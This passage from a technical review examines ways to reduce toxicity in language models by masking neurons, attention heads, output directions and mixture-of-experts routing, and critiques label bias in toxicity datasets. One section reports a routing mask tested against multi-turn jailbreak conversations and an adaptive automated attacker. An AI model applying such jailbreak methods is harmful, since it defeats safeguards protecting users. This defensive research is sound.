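| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | 6.24 | 6.78 | 6.96 |

AurA's largest reduction was on Mistral-7B, where toxicity fell from 0.380 to 0.173 and perplexity rose from 6.24 to 6.96. Zeroing did better than AurA by both measures on Mistral-7B and Llama 2. When Suau and colleagues searched for the best constant factor on Mistral-7B, they found that it was 0, which is the same as zeroing. The comparison favours zeroing in one respect, because they chose the best *k* for each model, while AurA had no tuning.

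Mistral-7B and Llama 2 have a newer kind of MLP that computes each neuron's activation as the product of two numbers. Suau and colleagues suspect that this matters but do not determine why. AurA can damp both numbers, so it can weaken an activation more than either damping factor would alone. For example, two factors of 0.4 can shrink the product to less than a sixth of its original value.

Perplexity also does not capture all of the damage. Zeroing and AurA left Llama 2 with almost the same perplexity, but its score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 49.0 to 31.8 per cent with zeroing and only to 46.4 with AurA. On Falcon-7B, AurA did more harm, cutting the score from 38.2 to 22.7 per cent, while zeroing left it at 37.9. Suau and colleagues found that some of the answers marked wrong were correct but wordier than the test allowed. More lenient marking still left a loss of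 about 9 points.

The classifier that graded the continuations was trained on Jigsaw data, including the 2018 collection, so the mask and the grader share a source of labels. Hartmann and colleagues warn about this circularity. A comparison by human annotators provides a check. They judged AurA's continuation less toxic than the original model's in 35 per cent of cases and more toxic in 14 per cent, but less coherent in 32 per cent and more coherent in 14 per cent. For Llama 2, they judged the original model more coherent in 50 per cent of cases and AurA more coherent in 7 per cent, a substantial loss of coherence.

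AurA also made toxic text harder to predict. Mistral-7B's perplexity on toxic Jigsaw comments rose from 168 to 299, an increase of 0.58 in loss, compared with 0.073 after the 12 cuts in GPT-2. Mistral-7B's loss on Wikipedia articles rose by 0.11. However, articles and comments differ in style as well as toxicity, so a fairer comparison would have included harmless comments.

What the harm set covers also limits the method. Suau and colleagues put instructions in front of the prompts to make Falcon-7B-instruct more toxic, and AurA halved the resulting toxicity on average. But when the instruction asked for the words of a "combative, unethical, and foolish person", toxicity fell only from 0.767 to 0.697. They suggest that the Jigsaw comments do not necessarily capture being unethical or foolish.

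Rodríguez and colleagues, some of whom had worked on AurA, later tested it on newer models. AurA lowered the share of toxic continuations from 4.17 to 2.12 per cent on Gemma 2 2B and from 5.80 to 1.90 per cent on Llama 3 8B, and hardly changed scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Their own method scales each activation and also adds a constant to it, so it is not purely a mask. It lowered the toxic share to 0.56 per cent on Gemma and 1.35 per cent on Llama, but also lowered their MMLU scores by 1.8 and 0.8 points respectively.

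All these interventions apply to every input. Suau and colleagues speculated that intervening only when relevant content appears would preserve more of the model's abilities. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) tested a similar idea with steering vectors and found a better tradeoff between toxicity and performance.

### A detector need not be a producer

The main objection to AurA is that a neuron that responds to toxic text does not necessarily help the model write it. AurA calculates each neuron's AUROC from text the model reads. A neuron that detects insults might help the model predict an apology or a moderator's warning, and in a chat model it might contribute to a refusal. Damping such a neuron makes the model worse at recognising abuse and does not reduce the toxicity of its output.

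The random-neuron control supports the conclusion that the selected neurons, as a set, affect toxic output. Suau and colleagues take it as confirmation that these neurons generate toxicity, but the result would be the same if only a few of them did and many others just detected it.

Detecting and producing toxic text are also linked in a language model, because an insult in the context makes another insult more likely. Damping detectors could therefore reduce toxicity by making the model less sensitive to insults in the prompt. If this were the main mechanism, AurA should work best on toxic prompts. But on Mistral-7B, it reduced the toxicity score by 69% on non-toxic prompts (from 0.283 to 0.088) and by only 34% on toxic ones (from 0.738 to 0.486). This is some evidence that AurA also damps neurons that help produce toxic text.

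Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, looked for the layers that register harmfulness and those that produce the harmful response. They paired harmful requests with nearly identical harmless ones. While the model processed a harmful request, they replaced one component's output with its output from the harmless run and measured whether the next-token probabilities moved towards those of the harmless run. Replacing the output of late MLPs moved them closer, while replacing the first attention layer's output moved them further away. They conclude that early layers register harmfulness and late MLPs produce the harmful response.

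Ganguli and Moraffah found that replacing small blocks of neurons had no significant effect. They attribute this to the responsible neurons being very sparse, but an effect spread over many neurons would explain it at least as well. Their study also concerns harmful requests, which may involve different mechanisms from toxic language. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces detection scores with a causal ranking of attention heads.

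### How much do toxic neurons explain?

Another approach is to take a model that training has already made less toxic and find out which neurons account for the change. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, did this for direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of fine-tuning. DPO uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and minimises

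−log σ(β[r(preferred) − r(rejected)])

Here r is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for a continuation to the original model's, β sets the strength, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred continuation gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Lee and colleagues had argued earlier in 2024 that DPO works mainly by damping a few toxic neurons. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to find a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to toxicity. They chose the 256 neurons whose output weights pointed most closely in that direction, whereas AurA selects neurons by what they respond to. Yang and colleagues then set only those 256 neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO.

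On Mistral-7B, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.507 to 0.191. Changing only the 256 neurons lowered it to 0.455, achieving 16.5 per cent of DPO's reduction. This share was 24 per cent in GPT-2 Medium, 3.1 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5 per cent in Gemma 2 2B. The rest of DPO's effect came from small shifts spread across the MLP neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons moved the residual stream away from the toxic direction, and the others moved it towards that direction.

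These percentages describe how DPO works and do not limit what a mask can achieve. DPO changes each neuron only slightly, whereas a mask could switch the same 256 neurons off. AurA also acts on far more than 256 neurons. The finding is still evidence against the idea that researchers can remove toxicity by locating a few neurons responsible for it.

Yang and colleagues also sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, according to whether a neuron's output weights point towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation is positive or negative. DPO weakens two of these groups and strengthens the other two. A mask with values between 0 and 1 can only weaken neurons, so it can imitate only the first of these changes. By the toxicity scores that Yang and colleagues report, shifting just the two weakened groups reproduces 98 per cent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, about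 62 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and Mistral-7B, and 12 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B.

The paper's own editing method uses all four groups, changing the activations of 55 per cent of neurons by 1 per cent each, up or down depending on the group. On Mistral-7B, this lowered toxicity to 0.125, below DPO's 0.191, with almost no change in perplexity. However, a measure of word overlap with real Wikipedia sentences fell from 0.221 to 0.202.

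### Acting on the output layer

In *Redefining Experts* (NeurIPS 2025), Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues distinguish "detection experts", which recognise toxic text, from "generation experts", which produce it, and object that AurA suppresses both. They also question whether AurA's neurons should be called experts. In Mistral, 23 per cent of neurons had an AUROC above 0.5, but only 9.5 per cent exceeded 0.55.

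Chance alone accounts for some of these small margins. With 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments, a neuron whose activity is unrelated to toxicity will usually score between about 0.47 and 0.53. This is a serious problem for a rule that treats all neurons above 0.5 alike. It matters less for AurA, which multiplies the output of a neuron at 0.53 by 0.94, though many small changes could add up.

Their alternative, EigenShift, changes only the model's last matrix, W, which turns the final hidden state h into a score for every token. A standard decomposition writes those scores as a sum:

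W h = σ₁(v₁·h)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·h)u₂ + …

Each term measures how far h points in a direction vᵢ, multiplies the result by a strength σᵢ, and adds a pattern uᵢ, scaled by that product, to the token scores. A mask can therefore act on each term separately. To choose among the terms, Shaik and colleagues collected the hidden states just before toxic and non-toxic tokens as the model generated text. They ranked the directions by the difference in average vᵢ·h between the two groups, then reduced σᵢ for the highest-ranked ones. Because the data come from the model's own writing, this selection is more closely tied to how the model produces text than AurA's is.

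The ranking, as described, depends on the sign of each difference, which is arbitrary because reversing the signs of vᵢ and uᵢ together leaves W unchanged. A direction strongly tied to toxicity may therefore have a large negative difference and land at the bottom of the list. Ranking by absolute value would avoid this.

On Llama 2, EigenShift cut the toxicity rate from 11.13 to 4.71 per cent and raised perplexity from 6.23 to 9.84. AurA reached a lower toxicity rate, 3.59 per cent, but with a perplexity of 19.3. Suau and colleagues measured a perplexity of 7.96 for AurA on the same model, so the two set-ups must differ. On Mistral, EigenShift had lower toxicity but higher perplexity than AurA. The zeroing baseline is also weak, with a perplexity above 43,000 on Llama 2, whereas Suau and colleagues got 7.92 by limiting how many neurons they zeroed.

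EigenShift changes the model more than its description suggests, since the Llama 2 result matches a setting that switches off 1,024 of the 4,096 directions. Weakening just five directions by 10 per cent left perplexity at 6.23 but apparently cut toxicity by 17 per cent. Such a small edit is unlikely to have so large an effect, so sampling noise or a mismatched baseline may account for part of every reduction.

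EigenShift leaves the hidden layers untouched, so they keep whatever information about toxicity they contain. But every answer passes through the altered output layer, so the edited model may not be able to use that information, for example to tell a user that a message is abusive. Shaik and colleagues report toxicity, perplexity and scores on three MMLU subjects, which do not show whether it can.

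### Extending AurA to images

In *SGM*, Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025) applied AurA's formula to models that take both images and text. They scored neurons in the MLPs that process images and text together, using each neuron's highest value over all image and text tokens. SGM applies the damping factors while the model runs, so an operator can turn the damping on or off. It increased response time by about 5 per cent.

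The scoring data consist of 2,163 pairs of responses to potentially harmful images. In each pair, one response is toxic and the other is a safe rewrite with similar content and format. This matching removes many irrelevant differences, but the rewriting may add a difference in style, because three open models wrote the toxic responses and GPT-4 wrote the safe ones. A neuron that responds to GPT-4's style could therefore be mistaken for one that responds to the absence of toxicity.

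On LLaVA-1.5-7B, prompts designed to elicit toxic answers produced harmful responses 45.0 per cent of the time, and SGM reduced this to 4.5 per cent. The model refused 0.2 per cent of the time with SGM, compared with 40.7 per cent with a competing method that checks the model's answer and replaces the image with a caption if the answer is unsafe. SGM lowered the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general image understanding, from 25.1 to 23.4. Calibration and safety testing used different examples from the same benchmark, so the result may not carry over fully to other kinds of harmful input.

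Wang and colleagues also tried factors calibrated on text alone. On 313 test examples, the harmful rate was 6 per cent, the same as with SGM. But 161 of the responses with text-only calibration were shorter than 50 tokens, compared with 3 with SGM, and the median length was 23 tokens instead of 88. The model kept 78.7 per cent of its original MM-Vet score with text-only calibration and 92.9 per cent with SGM. Comparing only the harmful rates would have missed these differences.

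## Masking attention heads and experts

AurA did not establish whether a neuron that responds to toxic text also helps produce it. The same question applies to attention heads, but it is easier to test because models have far fewer heads than neurons. LLaMA-3-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. In *CausalDetox* (April 2026), Wang and colleagues ranked these heads by how well each one predicts toxicity, and separately by a score meant to measure whether it helps cause toxicity. They then switched off the top heads from each ranking and compared the results.

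### How to switch off a head

Each head in a layer computes a vector z. The model multiplies each vector by a matrix W and adds up the results:

attention(h) = W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + … + W_H z_H

The program masks a head by multiplying the head's z by the mask value before this sum. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that instead zeroed a slice of the finished sum, which removes a little of every head's contribution. On a copying task in GPT-2 Small, the effects of the 144 heads under the wrong and the corrected method had a correlation of only 0.057. The two methods had none of their five most important heads in common.

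With the corrected method, Huang chose five heads on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Zeroing one of them raised the loss on the correct answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. Zeroing these heads also made arithmetic answers less likely, and in a larger rerun, their extra effect on copying was indistinguishable from chance. A random-head control can therefore show that the chosen heads matter, but not that they matter for one behaviour in particular.

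Partial masks may also work less well on heads than on neurons. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tested heads that affect whether a model complies with jailbreaks. Completely removing the selected heads reduced compliance and mostly preserved harmless behaviour, but scaling their output, for example by half, had weak and inconsistent effects.

### Predicting toxicity and causing it

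*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2021) illustrates the difference between prediction and cause with photographs of dogs. If most dogs in a collection stand on grass, grass predicts the label "dog" well, but adding grass to a picture does not add a dog. Similarly, an attention head that responds to the names of minority groups may predict toxicity in a collection where abusive comments often mention those groups, even if the head contributes nothing to the abuse.

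Researchers usually find predictive heads by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on each head's output to distinguish toxic from non-toxic text. They then rank the heads by their probes' accuracy.

The causal score in *CausalDetox* starts from definitions in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013). Let Z be 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and let Y be 1 if the text is toxic. Y(1) and Y(0) are the labels the text would have with the feature switched on and off. Then

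probability of necessity = P(Y(0) = 0, given Z = 1 and Y = 1)

probability of sufficiency = P(Y(1) = 1, given Z = 0 and Y = 0)

probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) = P(Y(0) = 0 and Y(1) = 1)

Necessity is the share of toxic texts with the feature that would have been harmless without it. Sufficiency is the share of harmless texts without the feature that would have been toxic with it. PNS is the share of all texts that would be toxic with the feature and harmless without it.

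PNS is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same text with the feature both on and off. Suppose an experiment switches the feature on in a random half of the texts and off in the other half, and 60 per cent are toxic with it and 20 per cent without it. PNS could then be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, because the feature might make some texts toxic and others harmless. It is exactly 0.4 only if the feature never prevents toxicity. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) warns that this assumption, and an alternative to it, may not hold in practice.

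### Estimating the score for a head

Wang and colleagues did not run such an experiment for each head. They estimated a lower bound on PNS from labelled sentences, adapting a formula by Wang and Jordan. They recorded every head's output on each sentence and trained a neural network to compress all these outputs into 32 numbers, c. These numbers stand for whatever the heads have in common, such as the topic and style of the sentence. For each head, they then fitted

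label = β₀ + β·z + γ·c + noise

For each sentence, let a be β·z minus its average and b be γ·c minus its average. The head's score is

(1/2σ²) × the sum over sentences of (a² + 2ab)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Since a² + 2ab equals (a + b)² − b², the score measures how much more the predicted label varies when the head's output is added to the shared context. This is still a measure of prediction, adjusted for context. It has a causal meaning only if c captures everything that influences both the head and the label.

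Wang and colleagues acknowledge that c may miss some of these influences and do not claim to have fully identified the causes. Adjusting for c may also remove part of the effect that the score should measure, because later heads take earlier heads' outputs as input, so some of what the heads share is the effect of one on another. As in AurA's scoring, the label describes the input sentence, not the text the model generates. The score is therefore a way of choosing candidates, and masking them is needed to show whether they help produce toxicity.

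### What paired sentences control for

If toxic and non-toxic sentences differ in topic, a head that responds to topic can get a high score. Wang and colleagues built ParaTox, a collection of paired sentences, to prevent this. They started with 6,514 sentences from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about social groups, and 14,200 from Implicit Hate, a set of hateful and harmless posts. For each sentence, they asked the language model Vicuna-13B for a toxic paraphrase and a non-toxic one. They chose Vicuna because the Llama models they tried often refused to write the toxic version.

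The pairs control well for topic and the group being discussed. They also hold the writer constant, unlike SGM's pairs, in which different models wrote the two sides.

The pairs do not control for politeness, because the instruction for the non-toxic version was to write a "polite and completely non-toxic" paraphrase. A head that responds to courtesy or formality could therefore score highly, and masking it might affect blunt but harmless text. Including rude but non-toxic sentences in the pairs would help separate politeness from toxicity.

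Meaning is harder to hold constant. An insult can often be removed from a complaint without changing the complaint. But when the claim itself is toxic, as in a sentence saying that women should obey their husbands, a harmless version has to say something else, so the pair can't differ in toxicity alone.

The labels and the missing pairs may add further bias. Wang and Jordan assume that annotators label an input based on what they see in it, whereas a ParaTox label records what the researchers asked Vicuna to write. The filter removed blank, irrelevant and nonsensical paraphrases, but its stated criteria did not require the paraphrases meant to be toxic to actually be toxic. Vicuna produced a valid toxic version for 99.57 per cent of the Implicit Hate sentences but only 88.4 per cent of the ToxiGen ones. Wang and colleagues think Vicuna blocked the more explicit and aggressive content. If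 so, the collection has too few examples of the worst abuse.

One of their steering experiments tested whether the pairing matters. They averaged the differences between the two sides of similar pairs to get a steering vector, which cut toxicity by 30.9 per cent. When they shuffled the non-toxic sentences, the effect almost disappeared. However, under their formula, reordering one side does not change the average difference. The shuffled version must have differed in some other way, perhaps by using different sentences or weights, so the experiment is weak evidence for the value of exact pairs.

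### The head-masking test

Wang and colleagues tested the rankings by switching off the top 6, 12, 24 and 36 heads in LLaMA-3-8B and scoring the model's continuations of ToxiGen prompts with Detoxify. Perplexity here refers to the generated text.

| Heads switched off | Toxicity, causal ranking | Toxicity, probe ranking | Perplexity, causal ranking | Perplexity, probe ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
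| 0 | 0.2499 | 0.2499 | 13.01 | 13.01 |
| 6 | 0.2327 (−6.9%) | 0.2443 (−2.2%) | 12.94 | 18.95 |
| 12 | 0.2250 (−10.0%) | 0.2577 (+3.1%) | 14.01 | 17.88 |
| 24 | 0.2179 (−12.8%) | 0.2372 (−5.1%) | 15.40 | 16.18 |
| 36 | 0.2088 (−16.4%) | 0.2392 (−4.3%) | 16.09 | 30.53 |

Heads that predicted toxicity well were poor targets for masking. Switching off 12 of them made the output slightly more toxic, and perplexity more than doubled when 36 were switched off. Choosing heads by the causal ranking worked better at every set size, and each larger set reduced toxicity further.

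The reduction is still modest, and switching off 36 heads raised perplexity by 24 per cent, to a level Wang and colleagues describe as near the baseline. The test had no random-head control, although the probe-ranked heads partly serve as one. Elsewhere in the paper, the unmodified model's toxicity score has a spread of ±0.034, not much smaller than the largest reduction, 0.041. The steady decline makes chance a less likely explanation, but each set of heads contains the smaller sets, so the four results are not independent.

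About 84 per cent of the toxicity score remained without the 36 heads, so most of the toxicity did not depend on them. The test therefore does not support Wang and colleagues' claim that their method isolates a minimal set of heads that are necessary and sufficient for toxicity. To test sufficiency, they would have to activate the heads in harmless text and see whether it became toxic.

The paper's larger reductions in toxicity come from adding steering vectors to the selected heads or fine-tuning them, so they do not measure the effect of masking. Steering 36 probe-ranked heads cut toxicity by 18 per cent in one experiment, compared with 4 per cent for switching off the same number. Apparently, steering a head can reduce toxicity even if the model does not need that head to produce toxic text.

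### Reversing heads that write toxic words

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) choose attention heads by the words they promote. The model's output matrix has one row for each token, and a head raises a token's score by writing a vector that points along that token's row. Given a list of toxic words, an algorithm approximates each head's outputs using only the rows for those words. A head ranks highly if the approximation explains a large share of the variation in its outputs.

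The method needs a word list instead of labelled sentences. Basile and colleagues had Llama 3.1 extract toxic words from the responses of Mistral-7B, the model they wanted to change. They then multiplied the output of the selected heads by −1, which reverses each head's contribution, whereas a mask can at most remove it. If a head adds 2 to the score of a slur, switching it off lowers the score by 2, while reversing it lowers the score by 4. The toxicity results therefore do not show how much switching the same heads off would achieve.

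They tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, with an added instruction not to say anything nice, and on Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), a set of prompts written to provoke harmful responses. As a control, they reversed ten random sets of heads from the same layers. They also counted toxic words they had kept out of the selection list. In the table, 1.00 is the unmodified model, and the random results are medians.

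| Prompts | Heads reversed | Toxic responses, selected heads | Toxic responses, random heads | Held-out toxic words, selected heads | Held-out toxic words, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 8 | 0.83 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 16 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.13 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 32 | 0.66 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 1.21 |
| TET | 8 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
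| TET | 16 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| TET | 32 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 1.02 |

The random-head results make it unlikely that general disruption explains the fall in toxicity. The drop in held-out words shows that the selected heads also promote words outside the list, although this drop did not occur on RealToxicityPrompts with eight heads masked.

Basile and colleagues do not report how the toxicity intervention affected the model's other abilities. In a separate experiment, reversing eight or more heads associated with country names hurt Mistral's answers to questions about countries more than its other answers. In an image-captioning model, reversing 16 colour-related heads removed 82 per cent of colour words and lowered a measure of caption quality by 9 per cent. Colours and countries have fairly complete word lists, but toxicity does not, since much implicit hate uses only ordinary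 words. Basile and colleagues warn that an incomplete or noisy list can lead to selecting the wrong heads.

Heads that visibly promote toxic words may also be the wrong place to intervene. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) decoded the words that different components of a model were promoting, then subtracted a toxicity direction from each component. In a model with 8 billion parameters, MLP outputs showed the least toxicity, but intervening on them reduced toxicity the most. The rank correlation between visible toxicity and the effect of intervening was −0.43. This correlation appears to rest on only six types of component, so it is weak evidence of a negative relationship, but it doesn't support choosing components by visible toxicity.

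### Changing which experts act

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router gives each expert a score for every token. Only the k experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted by score. Suppose four experts score 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.3, and k is 2. The model uses the first two experts. If a mask lowers the second expert's score by 0.6, to 0.9, the third expert replaces it.

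*MASCing*, by te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues (2026), learns adjustments of this kind. Its mask adds to the router's scores instead of multiplying an expert's output:

new score = old score + α·σ·s

Here s is the mask value for the expert, σ is the typical spread of scores in that layer, and α sets the overall strength. An s of 0 leaves the expert's score unchanged, a negative s makes the router less likely to choose the expert, and a positive s makes it more likely.

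Gradient descent cannot easily handle the abrupt step of choosing the top k experts, so te Lintelo and colleagues trained a small stand-in network. It takes the router's scores token by token and predicts whether the model will show the desired behaviour. They froze this network and searched for mask values that made it predict that behaviour, with a penalty on the total size of the values. They then set mask values with absolute values below 0.1 to zero. The mask applies only while the model processes the prompt, not while it generates the response.

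#### Data and results

One mask was meant to defend against jailbreaks spread over several turns. The safe examples were harmful instructions that the model refused, taken from the 520 in AdvBench. The unsafe examples came from 537 human-written jailbreak conversations, each cut off at the model's first harmful response. Both groups contain harmful requests, but they also differ in length and format, so the stand-in network could have learned to tell single instructions from long conversations.

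Another mask was meant to stop models from giving personal opinions on political questions, and its data avoid this problem better. Te Lintelo and colleagues asked 1,500 survey questions in five phrasings each and labelled each prompt by whether the model took a position. The same question could appear in both groups, which controls for topic much as ParaTox does. Unlike ParaTox's labels, which describe the text the model read, these labels describe how the model responded. The stand-in network predicted this behaviour less accurately than jailbreaks, averaging 84.1 per cent compared with 93.2 per cent.

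On a separate set of jailbreak conversations, the defensive mask raised the share that produced no harmful response from 52.5 to 83.9 per cent, averaged over seven models. An automated attacker that knew about the mask and adapted its questions was harder to stop, but the mask still raised the defence's success rate against it from 30.7 to 74.3 per cent on three models. The political mask raised the share of questions on which the model took no position from 31.8 to 75.4 per cent across four models.

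The defensive mask had small but consistent side effects. Refusals of harmless questions rose by 3.3 percentage points on average, and accuracy fell by 3.1 points on MMLU, 3.7 on school mathematics and 4.7 on instruction following. Anyone with enough access to a model to apply this mask can also use that access to weaken the model's safety.

#### Which experts, and how strongly

Moving the same mask values to other experts removed the defensive effect. On Qwen3-30B, the defence succeeded 47.2 per cent of the time without a mask and 89.2 per cent with one, but only 41.1 per cent when te Lintelo and colleagues moved the values to random experts throughout the model. The political mask's effect depended less on the choice of experts. On Phi-3.5-MoE, the mask raised the share of questions on which the model took no position from 34.3 to 78.1 per cent. Moving its values to random experts within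 the same layers still gave 58.9 per cent, so much of the effect came from the choice of layers.

Here too, a more accurate stand-in network did not always produce a better mask. When the stand-in network for political opinions on Phi-3.5-MoE processed the tokens in random order, it predicted the model's behaviour with 83.0 per cent accuracy, and its mask had a success rate of 41.2 per cent. A simpler network that averaged over the tokens was less accurate, at 81.6 per cent, but its mask had a success rate of 50.0 per cent.

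A search can also find mask values that change the stand-in network's prediction without changing the model's behaviour. Without the penalty on size, the political mask for Qwen3-30B changed the scores of 5,083 of the 6,144 experts and had no useful effect. The strength α needs careful tuning. On the data used for tuning, the defensive mask on Qwen3-30B worked in 89.2 per cent of conversations at α = 1.75 but in 23.1 per cent at α = 2, far worse than with no mask.

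## Errors and disagreement in toxicity labels

Almost every method described so far chooses components by comparing texts with different labels, so errors in the labels can cause errors in the mask. Many toxicity labels come from Jigsaw, either as votes from people who rated comments or as scores from Perspective API, which Jigsaw trained on such votes.

### From votes to a harm set

Jigsaw has published two large collections of comments labelled for toxicity. One has about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which 5,000 crowd-workers rated. AurA's scoring data come from this collection. The other has about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a news-site commenting platform that shut down in 2017. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes how raters labelled each of these comments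 "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". For 450,000 comments, raters also recorded which identities the text mentioned, such as a religion or a sexual orientation.

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the rating instructions were broader, because a comment could count as toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away. Jigsaw also reports that many labels can change when raters see the previous comment.

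Up to ten people rated most comments in the Civil Comments dataset, which gives the share who called each comment toxic. If four out of ten did, the score is 0.4. Researchers often turn this score into a yes-or-no label. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), for example, uses the majority view, so a comment scored 0.4 is non-toxic, and one scored 0.6 gets the same label as one scored 1. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) instead drops comments that between 10 and 50 per cent of raters called toxic. This removes doubtful examples from the non-toxic group, but a comment that 55 per cent of raters called toxic still counts as fully toxic.

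To label texts with Perspective, researchers choose a threshold for the score it predicts, such as the 0.9 used for the 4chan harm set. A high threshold selects texts that Perspective rates as very likely to be toxic, but even these ratings can be wrong. Hartmann and colleagues also note that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. Labels on longer posts therefore do not reflect anything after that point.

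### Features that go with the toxic label

In the Civil Comments data, 8.0 per cent of comments are toxic. The share rises to 28.4 per cent among comments that mention homosexuality, 21.3 per cent for transgender people and 13.7 per cent for women. Some of this excess is real, since people do post abuse about these groups. But even if every label were correct, the word "gay" would help to separate toxic from non-toxic comments, and a mask could rely on it even though most comments that mention homosexuality are not toxic.

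Borkan and colleagues showed that Perspective had learned this association. They built 77,000 simple sentences from templates, half of them toxic, using 50 identity terms. For each term, they computed the probability that a toxic sentence without the term would score higher than a harmless sentence with it. For "homosexual", this was only 0.43 in the first version of the classifier, so the harmless sentence usually got the higher toxicity score. Jigsaw then added harmless comments that mention such identities to the training data. By version 6, the probability had risen from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay". On real comments, the improvement was mainly in short ones, where Jigsaw had added the most data.

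Zhou, Sap and colleagues measured similar associations in 86,000 tweets that did not come from Jigsaw (*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, 2021). They used word lists to find swearing and identity terms, and a statistical model to estimate whether each tweet was in African American English. They also trained a classifier on the labels and counted how many harmless tweets it flagged as toxic.

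| Feature of the tweet | Correlation with the toxic label | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Swear words | 0.67 | 64.7% |
| Slurs and similar identity terms | 0.26 | 85.7% |
| Neutral identity terms | 0.04 | 10.2% |
| African American English | 0.41 | 16.8% |

The 85.7 per cent figure appears to be based on only about 14 harmless tweets. The association with neutral identity terms is far weaker here than in the Civil Comments data, so researchers need to check each harm set separately.

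Much swearing really is abusive, so a correlation between swearing and toxic labels does not prove that the labels are wrong. Zhou and colleagues found more direct evidence of errors in the toxicity labels on tweets in African American English. They had GPT-3 rewrite tweets labelled toxic into white-aligned English, the variety more typical of white Americans. If a classifier judged the rewritten tweet harmless, they changed the original label to non-toxic, which they did for 954 of 8,260 tweets. They checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84 per cent of them, which implies that roughly one in ten of the toxic labels on these tweets was wrong.

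### Disagreement between annotators

Krippendorff's alpha measures how much raters agree, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.27 for a large toxicity dataset with raters from many backgrounds. Collecting more ratings per item makes the average more precise but does not increase agreement. The same paper reports an alpha of 0.24 for a dataset of safety judgements with 123 ratings per item.

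In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied how raters' beliefs and identities affect their judgements. They asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found posts that expressed prejudice against Black people less offensive (correlation of −0.51), as did conservative participants (−0.37). Participants with more traditional values were more offended by swearing that was not aimed at any group (0.25).

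The results for African American English were much weaker. Participants with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to rate harmless posts in this dialect as racist, with a correlation of 0.09, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation. Their beliefs had no significant effect on how offensive they found these posts. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which combined dialect with swearing or slurs. Conservative raters found the posts in African American English both more offensive and more racist.

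Raters' own race did not significantly affect their ratings of dialect in either study. Recruiting more Black raters may therefore not be enough to correct the dialect labels. However, only 13 per cent of the participants in the first study were Black, so that study could have missed a small difference.

*ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings from members of the group a text is about with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders rated content aimed at Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members did. For content aimed at Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the disagreements were split about evenly between harm that only members saw and harm that only outsiders saw. Shifting all of the outsiders' ratings by the same amount would therefore not correct them.

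Researchers who reuse a dataset often cannot find out who labelled it. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that more than half of them (78) do not report who the annotators were. It also found that 48 datasets settle disagreements by simple majority and 9 discard the texts on which annotators disagreed.

### What detoxification did to minority language

Two studies from 2021 found that making a model less toxic did more damage to its handling of text by or about minorities. Neither study tested a component mask. Xu and colleagues applied four methods to GPT-2 Medium, using labels from Civil Comments:

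- fine-tuning on non-toxic comments
- PPLM, which adjusts the model's hidden states during generation to lower a classifier's toxicity score
- GeDi, which combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller second model
- an output filter, which generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic

They measured perplexity on harmless tweets for the first three methods, but not for filtering, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 (a rise of 0.74 in loss) on tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 (a rise of 1.46) on tweets that mention minority identities.

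To compare dialects, Xu and colleagues used pairs of tweets with the same content in white-aligned and African American English. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions. With GeDi at the strongest setting tested, it was nearly 400 times as high. That setting is extreme, and they used a much weaker one for their main comparison. When human raters judged which generated text stayed on topic, they preferred GeDi's continuations half as often after prompts in African American English as after prompts in white-aligned English.

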